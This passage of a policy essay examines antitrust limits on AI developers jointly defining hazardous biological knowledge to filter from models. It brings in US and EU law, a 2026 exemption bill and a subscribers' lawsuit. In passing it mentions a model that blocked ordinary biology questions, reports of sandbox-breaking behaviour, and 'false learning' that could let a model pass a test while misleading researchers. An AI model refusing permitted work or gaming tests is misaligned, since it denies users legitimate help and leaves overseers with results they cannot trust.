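Joint research is safe because it doesn't restrict any company's products. Developers could hire biologists together, train small models with different filters and publish the results. In a 2026 comment, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, urges the authorities to presume that joint AI research helps competition if the companies limit it to research and testing and stay free to compete. The risk would rise if the companies also promised not to do their own research, or not to act on the results until everyone was ready. The government alleged something close to this in 1969.

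A shared test set adds little legal risk so long as each developer decides for itself how to respond to its score. The risk could rise if developers agreed not to release any model that scores above a certain level, because the agreement would control which products reach the market and a court could treat it as a limit on output.

A voluntary standard carries the dangers seen in the conduit case. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that agreement on a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". Most lower courts nevertheless apply the rule of reason, because standards can do much good. Developers may also have little choice in practice about following a voluntary standard. If large customers refused to buy models that didn't meet it, a small developer that nobody had consulted could lose business, as the plastic manufacturer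 did.

A binding promise to remove the listed knowledge is the hardest agreement to judge. An opponent would call it a limit on output, which courts normally condemn per se. Developers would answer that every safety standard keeps some products off the market, and that they remain free to set prices and release as many models as they like. Courts also hesitate to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with, so the rule of reason seems more likely. Felstead sees a considerable risk of per se treatment for a formal agreement to pause development, but unlike a pause, a removal promise would still let developers release products without the listed knowledge.

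Enforcement would increase the risk. According to the conduit decision, courts are stricter with companies that jointly enforce a standard than with companies that only agree on one. A removal agreement needs some way to check compliance, and every inspection report or penalty clause would help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed. Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same independent auditor. In his discussion of pauses, Felstead finds that design easier to defend, but not safe, because one company's obligations may still depend on another's results.

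Exchanging plans for future models is risky even if nobody promises anything. If one company knows that a rival's next model will lack virus engineering and come out in March, it can plan its own model accordingly. The carmakers' discussions of tank sizes removed the same kind of uncertainty about rivals' plans. Passing the information through an outside body doesn't necessarily remove the risk. ICLE (2026), a submission from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes a US case against RealPage, whose software used competitors' private data to recommend rents to landlords. The proposed settlement allows recommendations based on a landlord's own data or on public data.

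Developers can usually agree on what is dangerous without seeing one another's plans. They can share documents that their filters missed, or results from models already on sale. But uncertainty about the law seems to discourage useful exchanges. ICLE cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about rivals copying their models' abilities, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that antitrust fears may explain this. The companies may also have wanted to keep unreleased models secret from a competitor.

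Refusing to deal with firms that don't comply would turn a standard into a boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), dress designers refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs, and the Supreme Court condemned the boycott even though the designers said they were fighting piracy. *Radiant Burners* (1961) is a closer parallel to a shared AI standard. The Court let a manufacturer go ahead with a lawsuit claiming that a gas industry association had unfairly denied its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies had then refused to supply gas for it.

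Later decisions apply the per se rule to boycotts mainly when the group controls something that competitors need. That could be true here, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum and also run the largest cloud services, which many smaller developers rent to train and run their models. If the three agreed not to host any model that failed the common definition, a newcomer might be unable to find a host. Each company could still adopt such a policy on its own.

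A promise not to remove more knowledge than the list covers carries the most legal risk of the seven. Developers couldn't claim that it protected the public or improved their products, and European authorities have already fined companies for very similar conduct.

### Existing protections and their gaps

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and widened in 1993, gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, which means weighing their effects on competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Those that notify the Department of Justice and the FTC are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. The winning side can sometimes recover its legal fees. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research results, so a joint programme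 on filtering would probably qualify.

The Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a product, as well as exchanges of information about prices, sales or marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require. Developers could use the Act to work out a definition together, but probably not to bind themselves to apply it to their products.

In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies through the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, which Abbott cites as a model for AI safety standards. To qualify, a body has to develop its standards through open and balanced procedures, with due process and a right of appeal. The Act protects the organisation but not the companies that take part, so a steel producer that packed a meeting today would still be exposed to liability. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and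 Google are planning would have to include other interests in the process to qualify.

A company can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2020, for example, the Department concluded that a platform for licensing 5G patents was unlikely to harm competition, partly because patent owners could still license separately. A similar request from AI developers might describe a published minimum that members may exceed. The Department could approve the plan, threaten to sue or decline to say. Felstead knew of no such request by frontier developers in 2025 and thought the chance that the Department would decline to say might be deterring them, since they would draw attention to the plan without gaining any certainty. A favourable letter doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs,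 and the Department can change its mind.

Cybersecurity is a more permissive precedent. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This information is mostly technical, such as malware signatures, and reveals little about prices or business plans. The statement was only policy, but in 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted the exchange of threat indicators and defensive measures from the antitrust laws.

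Developers might argue that sharing documents their filters missed is comparable. A filter for hacking knowledge comes closest to the wording of the 2015 act, but a filter for pathogen knowledge falls outside it. Neither the statement nor the act covers a promise about what a product will contain. Proposals for a similar AI exemption became part of a wider political dispute in 2026.

From 2000 to 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC had guidelines describing cooperation they would normally leave alone, including many arrangements between companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. The 20% limit would have helped small developers, but it probably would not have covered an agreement among the largest ones.

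Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty similarly prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows those whose benefits outweigh the harm, provided that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits and the restrictions are necessary. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use it on fair terms.

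The guidelines have more specific rules for sustainability standards, such as limits on pollution. Companies must stay free to adopt a higher standard than the one they agreed on, the same principle applied in the carmakers' case. They must also avoid forcing outsiders to comply and exchanging sensitive information that the standard doesn't need. It is unclear whether a filter against weapons knowledge would count as a sustainability standard. The guidelines give examples such as reducing pollution and protecting human rights, but don't mention AI models.

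EU law may also be more open to the argument that a filter protects people who aren't buying anything. Under the guidelines, companies can count benefits to society at large if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the customers in the market. Most users of AI models would benefit from a lower risk of an epidemic, but the companies would have to show that the risk had fallen, and nobody can yet measure that. According to ICLE, the EU also exempts some joint research by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, a limit the leading developers could easily exceed.

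### When a government draws the line

If Congress required every developer to remove a list of topics, companies that complied would be obeying the law, and a plaintiff would have no agreement between them to challenge. Felstead draws the same conclusion about pauses, where a legal duty to stop would not violate antitrust law even though it would cut output. A legal duty also solves the problem of enforcement, because a regulator would carry out inspections and impose fines instead of leaving this to rivals.

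OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could draft a definition and campaign together for Congress to make it law. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in the conduit case that competitors have full antitrust immunity when they jointly lobby a government, even for a rule that hurts a rival. The developers would risk antitrust liability if they began enforcing the draft among themselves before Congress acted. In the conduit case, the plastic manufacturer received damages for the harm that the private code itself did to its sales, but not for the harm caused by governments making the code law.

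Official encouragement gives much less protection than a legal duty. In 1940, in *Socony-Vacuum*, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and held that tacit approval by federal officials would not have given them immunity. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it would give little protection to any private agreement its signatories based on it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may offer a middle course. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and gives participating companies a defence against antitrust claims. Nobody has yet tested whether it could cover an agreement on hazardous knowledge.

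A state that wrote its own definition would have to keep control of it. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, a state agency run mostly by practising dentists, which had told people without dental licences to stop offering teeth whitening. The Court refused the board antitrust immunity because no state official outside the profession had supervised the decision. If California let AI companies write and administer its definition with little supervision, they could be denied immunity too.

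A government list also protects companies from competition law only when they agree to do what it requires. The European carmakers already had legal limits on nitrogen oxides, and the Commission fined them for agreeing not to do better than those limits. If a list set a mandatory minimum for all developers, each would still need to decide alone whether to remove more hazardous knowledge.

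## The dispute over an antitrust exemption in 2026

By December 2026 no US court or agency had decided whether rival AI developers may adopt a shared definition of hazardous knowledge. Congress, the antitrust agencies and a group of paying chatbot users had all taken up the wider question of how far the companies may cooperate on safety, but most of that argument concerned agreements to slow AI development. Those agreements carry more legal risk than a shared definition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that plaintiffs could describe a slowdown as competitors agreeing to restrict output or hold back innovation. Two developers who agreed on which virology papers to delete could still compete on everything else. Officials' statements about a slowdown are therefore only indirect evidence of how they would treat a shared definition.

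### Two years without guidelines

Companies had lacked general guidance on cooperation since the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson blamed the Biden-era decision on "spite and resentment", according to AI Central's blog post *The “Safety” Cartel*. The agencies accepted comments from February to May 2026, and RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other organisations asked them to address AI security specifically. In September the Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, and in mid-November antitrust experts were still asking for it.

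The old guidelines were not written with AI in mind, so they would not have settled whether developers could share a boundary. Their absence matters more inside companies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms directly. A researcher who finds that her company's filter missed a group of papers on pathogens, and suspects that a rival's filter missed them too, would probably need a lawyer's approval before writing to the rival, and she may be too busy to ask.

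### Distillation

The most specific evidence that antitrust fears prevent cooperation concerns distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its answers. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut that lead to four to six months. No single company can see a whole distillation campaign, but companies could compare suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of behaviour. However, Meserole said the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

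The Just Security article quotes this testimony in support of a bill that the article's authors' institute helped shape, and the Forum's members would benefit from an exemption. The example is still persuasive, because every closed developer loses when someone copies its model. If the companies hesitated even in this case, their lawyers' caution probably had some effect.

Distillation also affects where developers should draw their boundaries. A company can train its model to refuse questions about weapons, but Just Security notes that such safeguards do not reliably transfer to a distilled copy along with the model's abilities. A model that never learned the dangerous material can't pass it on, although whoever copies the model can still add that material from other sources. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable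 model while developing Kimi K3, so the problem already affects open-weight models.

### The Schiff-Banks bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a companion bill in the House. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

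- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, distilling or weaponising AI in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- AI substantially helping someone develop or use a CBRN weapon or an offensive cyber weapon;
- AI disrupting critical infrastructure, with significant effects on security or public health;
- AI substantially reducing people's ability to oversee it or shut it down;
- AI improving itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
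- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Hazardous knowledge falls under the weapons risk. The bill would protect two kinds of conduct. Companies could exchange information and assistance about a covered risk, and they could agree to reduce a covered risk by delaying or "otherwise limiting" the release, development or training of AI. Companies making the second kind of agreement would first have to send the Department of Justice written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction.

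The drafters seem to have had slowdowns and limited releases in mind, and the bill does not mention removing knowledge from models. The table shows how the bill's text would apply to agreements that developers might make about hazardous knowledge.

| Agreement | Would the bill protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write a definition together, or share documents that filters missed | Probably | It is an exchange of information about weapons risks |
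| Promise to remove everything on a list | Arguably, after notice | It limits what companies train their models on |
| Refuse to host models that don't comply | Unclear | The ban on boycotts applies only to information sharing |
| Promise not to remove more than the list | Almost certainly not | It doesn't reduce any covered risk |

The dispute over boycotts has shown that the bill differs from its sponsors' description of it. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), a summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, says that boycotts remain illegal. In the bill, that limit refers only to the clause on exchanging information. Cloud companies that jointly refused to host a newcomer's model could try to defend the refusal as an agreement to limit the "deployment" of AI, but they would still have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose.

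That condition is strict. No more than an insubstantial part of the companies' conduct could serve any other purpose, and the companies would have to prove this and their good faith on the balance of probabilities. The steel producer in the conduit case had mixed motives and would probably have failed such a test. The exemption is also a defence that companies raise after someone has sued them, so it would not prevent a lawsuit.

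A developer could use information from a rival only for security, and would need internal controls to limit other uses. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if the companies had acted in good faith. The government might use this power against a common definition with a serious omission if developers had dropped their own stricter boundaries to adopt it.

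Like the companies' own frameworks, the bill does not quantify "substantially". If developers agreed to remove general methods of virus engineering, a plaintiff could argue that the topic contributes too little to making a weapon to count as a covered risk, and a judge would have to decide. The notices to the Department would also be exempt from public disclosure, so unless developers chose to publish their definition, they could bind themselves to one that biologists outside the companies had never seen.

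Google supports the bill. In a statement released by Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026), John Connell, a Google vice president, said the bill would let the industry collaborate on "much-needed standard and benchmarks". A shared test of hazardous knowledge would be such a benchmark, though Connell did not mention one.

The bill's progress is hard to establish. FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), showed no House action by August beyond referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day of introduction. Latta had also offered a similar exemption in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the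 year, before further negotiations. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg and one unnamed person, reported that lawmakers had added the Schiff-Banks proposal to the defence bill. These accounts may conflict, since Gold's headline says only that senators "sought" to add the exemption.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators had not released the final defence bill by 4 December. It was therefore still uncertain whether the exemption had survived. If it had not, the sponsors would have to start again in the new Congress in January 2027. They would have some support there, because Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who also sponsored the House bill, now help lead a cross-party AI safety caucus that Lau and colleagues say has more than two dozen members.

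### Amodei's request and the officials' replies

The argument became much more public on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He wrote that the government should mediate talks between rival companies, or at least allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

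Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. He compared this to airlines cooperating on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

Amodei and OpenAI may have been thinking of different agreements. A waiver for conversations would help developers draft a common definition, which is already fairly safe under antitrust law, but it might not cover a binding promise to apply one. Others in the industry wanted more. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

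The phrase in Koenig's headline comes from Ferguson, who said on 15 September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He said that combining one with regulation sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest companies from challengers. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers and smaller technology companies shared this worry.

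A legal analysis on Mondaq collects replies from other current and former officials who also doubted that an exemption was necessary. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws already dealt with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in the same period, said companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products. He added that legitimate work together on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

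These replies encourage joint research on a definition, but leave it unclear whether developers could adopt a binding boundary. Woodward alluded to the 2014 policy statement that reassured companies sharing information about cyber threats. The Mondaq analysis describes that statement as a good template for exchanging model vulnerabilities, reports of misuse and defensive techniques, but places technical standards, model capabilities and release dates closer to the subjects on which companies compete. A list of hazardous papers that several filters had missed resembles the vulnerability and misuse reports, while a rule about what knowledge every developer's model may contain belongs with technical standards and model capabilities.

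Developers could test the officials' confidence by asking the Department for a business review letter on a specific plan. The Department revived these letters in July 2026, though it withdrew an old one in August. Just Security objects that the procedure often takes months. This delay is a serious problem for companies facing a distillation campaign, but a much smaller one for developers who want to agree on a list of topics and revise it once a year.

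### The Chamber of Commerce survey

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The question did not mention shared definitions. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help.

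One respondent suggested that a standard-setting organisation might address the safety concerns under existing law. This is the most useful answer for a shared definition, because developers could write one through such a body and each company could decide whether to follow it. Another respondent warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. A third thought the engineers' case of 1978 arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and therefore wanted guidance that could be amended easily. At least one respondent wanted either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. Another preferred direct regulation of frontier AI, arguing that developers had already shown they lack the right incentives.

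The experts disagreed about how much current law allows, but hardly any wanted Congress to write a special exemption. Supporters of the Schiff-Banks bill reasonably answer that guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, and a private lawsuit was already under way.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded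 favourably. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, so by the same reasoning they would not object to a developer setting its own removal boundary, however strict. A shared boundary would give them an argument much like their current one, since subscribers could claim that competition would have produced at least one model with more knowledge of biology. That loss might be easier to measure than the harm from a slowdown, because researchers can test a filtered model against an unfiltered one. Few subscribers would persuade a court that they had paid for instructions on obtaining dangerous pathogens, but they would have a stronger claim if the shared filter had also removed ordinary biology.

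The case could also affect how developers announce a definition of hazardous knowledge. If the court accepts public statements of support as evidence of an agreement, executives who praise the same definition on the same day would be taking a legal risk. If it requires proof of a mutual commitment, developers would have more room to adopt a published definition individually.

The court does not appear to have reached that question. In November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that a federal judge in California had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from a proposed class action by AI users, apparently the same case. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

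### Legal fear or commercial reluctance

There is real evidence that AI developers fear antitrust liability, though much of it comes from people who want the law changed. In addition to Meserole's testimony, Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as an obstacle in off-the-record meetings. Anthropic has said publicly that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether AI companies can collaborate on safety standards. The worry is also reasonable, because the subscribers sued within a week of some public statements.

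But legal fear does not explain why developers have done so little of what the law clearly allows. Each company could independently publish a detailed account of what it removes, but almost none has. Developers could also fund joint experiments on filtering, which the 1984 research act probably protects. Antitrust caution did not stop members of the Frontier Model Forum from cooperating on capability thresholds and jailbreak grading, and the Forum has published shared work on both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body together, while OpenAI says it needs no waiver. Woodward's offer of a meeting has been open since September, but there is no public sign that anyone has used it to propose a common definition.

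Commercial pressure fits this record better. Strict developers risk losing customers to looser rivals, and in the July statement, employees at several companies recognised similar pressure over the pace of development. Just Security, which argues for an exemption, accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Doubt about filtering matters too, because a company that prefers screening, as Anthropic does, has little reason to negotiate a shared definition of what to remove, whatever the law allows.

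The two explanations probably apply to different steps. Commercial reluctance and technical doubt better explain why developers have not taken the low-risk step of writing a common definition. Antitrust law could become the main obstacle if they had a definition and wanted to bind one another to it. Legal uncertainty may also discourage companies from starting work on a definition, because one without binding promises may seem pointless to a developer worried about losing customers. If Congress passed the exemption and developers still made no progress on a definition within a year or two, it would be hard to keep blaming the law.

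## Designs between one shared boundary and many separate ones

Developers can share part of a boundary and keep the rest separate. They could agree on a short list of topics, a test, a duty to explain their choices, a way to report mistakes, or a way to give verified scientists access to knowledge that the public can't get.

To compare these designs, suppose vaccine makers routinely use a laboratory technique that could also shorten one step in altering a dangerous virus. Questions about it would belong in BioTIER's middle set, the dual-use questions that specialists want models to answer only for verified scientists. Of the three developers from the switching example, D has deleted the technique from its training text, E's model has learned it but refuses to discuss it, and F's model explains it to anyone.

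### How a change reaches a model already in use

Every design needs a way to make changes, because scientists publish new methods and lists contain mistakes. A company that runs its own models can change within days what they refuse. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, blocked many ordinary biology questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further drop of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

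Removing knowledge from a model takes longer than screening questions about it. Deleting documents only affects the next pretraining run, and several releases may share one run, as Moonshot AI's last two large models apparently do. Unlearning is faster but easy to reverse. A workable rule would give companies that host their own models a few weeks to start screening questions about a newly listed topic, and would have them delete material on that topic from the text for their next pretraining run. An open-weight developer could change only its next model.

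Restoring a topic is probably easier than removing one. In the protein-model experiment, retraining on the missing viral sequences cost less than 80 dollars. Retraining a general language model would cost more, but its developer already has the deleted documents. A list that wrongly includes a harmless topic is therefore easier to correct than one that omits a dangerous topic, if somebody notices the mistake.

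### A common floor with free additions

Developers could share a minimum definition that covers only the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. They would agree on a written list of these topics, a confidential set of example documents, and the minimum percentage of those documents that each filter must catch. Each developer would still build its own filter.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), every member's safety framework included refusal training and automated monitoring, but only some included data filtering. Developers could first agree on a minimum set of requests that models should refuse, and later on what knowledge to remove, although a shared minimum for refusals does little for open-weight models.

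The floor would not cover the vaccine technique, so D would keep deleting it, E would keep refusing requests for it, and anyone E refused could ask F. The floor removes differences between developers only on topics where specialists hardly disagree.

A panel of outside biologists and security officials could keep the list up to date. Any developer or scientist could propose a change, and the panel would publish its reasons unless they were dangerous to reveal. If new research showed that the technique helped attackers much more than anyone had thought, the panel could add it. E already refuses questions about it. F would have perhaps 30 days to start refusing them, and both would delete the technique from their training data before their next pretraining run. If F missed the deadline, the panel could announce that F no longer met the floor and leave the response to customers and regulators.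 The other developers could not safely agree to cut F off, because a joint refusal to deal carries a high antitrust risk.

A floor may also lead strict developers to relax their standards towards it, since D might see no point in deleting a technique that F explains to everyone. The agreement can let D stay stricter than the floor, but it can't give D a commercial reason to do so.

### A shared test with separate filters

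With a shared test, every model would have to score below an agreed limit on private questions, whatever filter its developer used. An outside body would hold the questions and use them to test a version of each model that doesn't refuse to answer.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information from biology tests into what can be made public, what should stay within trusted networks that include rival developers, and what should go only to the few organisations that need it to make a decision. Private question sets belong to the most restricted level, although the Forum suggests that sharing them through networks such as its own may sometimes be useful. That would suit practice questions, but developers should not see the final test questions.

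Outside testing for biological risk would fill a gap. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, notes that the company gave outside reviewers a near-final version of the model for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour. The company disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks.

A single total score could hide how a model handles the vaccine technique. Suppose 10 of 400 four-option questions concern the technique and the highest acceptable score is 35%. If F's model answered all ten correctly and guessed the rest, it would score about 27% and pass. A separate limit for each topic would catch this, but ten questions are too few for a reliable result, since a model that only guessed would get at least five right about 8% of the time.

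Developers could also choose harmful methods. The Forum's list of safeguards includes "false learning", an experimental method of training a model on plausible but wrong information about dangerous procedures. A model trained this way might pass the test and mislead vaccine researchers. An auditor could suspect false learning if the model scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it learned to avoid the right answers.

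The test's holder would propose new questions, and outside biologists would review them. Screening can't help a developer pass, because the test bypasses refusals. A model that knows a newly added topic would therefore fail until its developer made it unlearn the topic or released a successor. To be fair to developers of older models, the holder could report which version of the test each model passed and set a deadline for passing the new one. If F missed the deadline and kept selling a model that had passed only the old version, the holder would publish that fact, and a regulator could decide whether to act.

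### Separate boundaries with published reasons

Developers could keep their own boundaries and explain where they depart from a common reference text, perhaps one based on the pathogen data levels that biologists have proposed. British listed companies similarly comply with each provision of their corporate governance code or explain why they haven't. An AI developer would state for each topic whether it removes the knowledge, refuses questions about it or answers them, and why.

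D might write that the vaccine technique shortens a dangerous step, while F might write that textbooks teach it and vaccine makers need it. E might explain that it shares the technique only with scientists it has vetted. Biologists could challenge these reasons, and vaccine researchers would know which model to use, but so would attackers. Developers could publish their reasons on disputed dual-use topics and share their reasons on the most dangerous topics only with a regulator or a small group of experts.

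The Forum's reporting levels allow for this. They keep training data details private, but according to a footnote, developers may want to announce that they have excluded a subject such as virology. Some experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a company claims that its model lacks an ability, because outsiders need to check such a claim. Anthropic's August explanation of Fable's biology blocks is a partial example, since the company gave its reasons and named fields it still blocks. But the explanation covers only one company's refusals, and readers have no reference text to compare it with.

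The scientists who wrote the reference text would propose revisions, and each developer would have perhaps 60 days to update its statement. Updating a statement is quick because the model doesn't have to change. F could keep explaining the technique indefinitely as long as its statement said so. A developer that published nothing would face only bad publicity unless a law required a statement, but one that published a false statement could face legal claims for misleading its customers.

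### Sharing gaps instead of definitions

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The same approach could cover mistakes in filters. A developer that found a mistake would report it, and the others would check their own models for it. They would not need to agree on a full definition of hazardous knowledge.

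The Frontier Model Forum would restrict details of how to exploit a particular model to those who need them, until the developer has fixed the problem or a set time, such as 12 months, has passed. A warning that names neither the model nor the method can go to other developers earlier. If D found that its keyword filter had missed papers on the technique because they used abbreviations, it could quickly warn the others that keyword filters miss such papers. Sharing the papers themselves would be harder, because the Forum would keep private the specific training data that makes a model better at a biology test. D could instead describe the papers or supply test questions on them.

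The waiting period suits software flaws better than material a filter failed to delete. A company that hosts its model can add a screen within days and then share the details. An open-weight developer can't fix the copies people have downloaded, so it might keep the details private for the full 12 months while other developers' filters miss the same material. The members' caution about antitrust law, which the Forum's director described to Congress, could slow sharing further.

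The other developers would also have to decide whether D's report described a mistake, since F would reply that it left the technique in on purpose. In the earlier calculation, where five developers each err on 10% of items, someone who tries every model finds 410 of 1,000 dangerous items. If the developers found and fixed half of these gaps, about 205 would remain, about twice as many as under a shared definition with the same error rate.

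If developers copied one another's deletions without review, almost no dangerous item would remain, but every model would also lack the 410 harmless items that at least one developer had wrongly removed, compared with 100 under a shared definition. A biologist therefore needs to assess each report before other developers act on it.

Each report is in effect a proposed update that isn't put to a vote. Companies that host their models could respond within days by screening, and all developers could correct their filters before the next pretraining run. A developer could ignore reports without consequence, because outsiders never see them. The Forum could publish how many reports each member had received and acted on, without describing their contents.

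### A public floor with wider access for verified researchers

Developers could apply the same minimum restrictions to the general public and give vetted scientists more access. These restrictions could then cover some dual-use topics, because vetted scientists who need that information could still get it.

Vetting a scientist doesn't help if the model never learned the knowledge they need. A developer could train two models, one with the knowledge and one without, train a single model with the knowledge and restrict access to it, or let a filtered model consult a protected library of papers. The *Deep Ignorance* tests in which models were given relevant passages suggest that the library might work.

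Anthropic screens requests. Its system card for the June models (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable for high-risk subjects. A scientist who moves from Fable to Mythos can get answers that Fable refuses to give, but any knowledge removed from the model is missing from both. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Anthropic has the less capable Opus 5 answer instead.

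Anthropic opened Mythos to biologists gradually. In late August, its *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug-development queries, which left most biologists and chemists with Opus models. Anthropic was building an access programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. Days later, *Made with Fable 5.1* said that enrolment for scientists would open soon, and by late November researchers could apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the users as vetted organisations but does not list the admission criteria. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Its *Rare disease research grants* offered a narrower route, with possible exemptions for funded projects that ran into its biology classifiers.

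OpenAI organises access around a specialised model and a purpose. According to the Hindustan Times, it released GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences, in April 2026. In late May it started the Rosalind Biodefense programme, which sponsors vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools and gives access to government partners. OpenAI also offers vetted applicants a $50,000 bounty for breaking its biology safeguards. The newspaper does not describe the vetting. Google DeepMind also has a trusted access programme, but its public commitments in biology are vaguer.

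There is no public evidence that any of the three companies accepts another's vetting. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme although he already belonged to OpenAI's. One user's experience in another field is weak evidence, but it is consistent with each company having designed its programme for its own models.

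If companies recognised one another's vetting, small laboratories would have to prove their identity only once. But someone who deceived one company would gain access to all of their models, and a researcher whom one company wrongly rejected might have nowhere else to apply. It would be safer for an independent body to confirm who people are and where they work, and for each company to decide alone what to let them do. A shared list of banned users would look more like a boycott.

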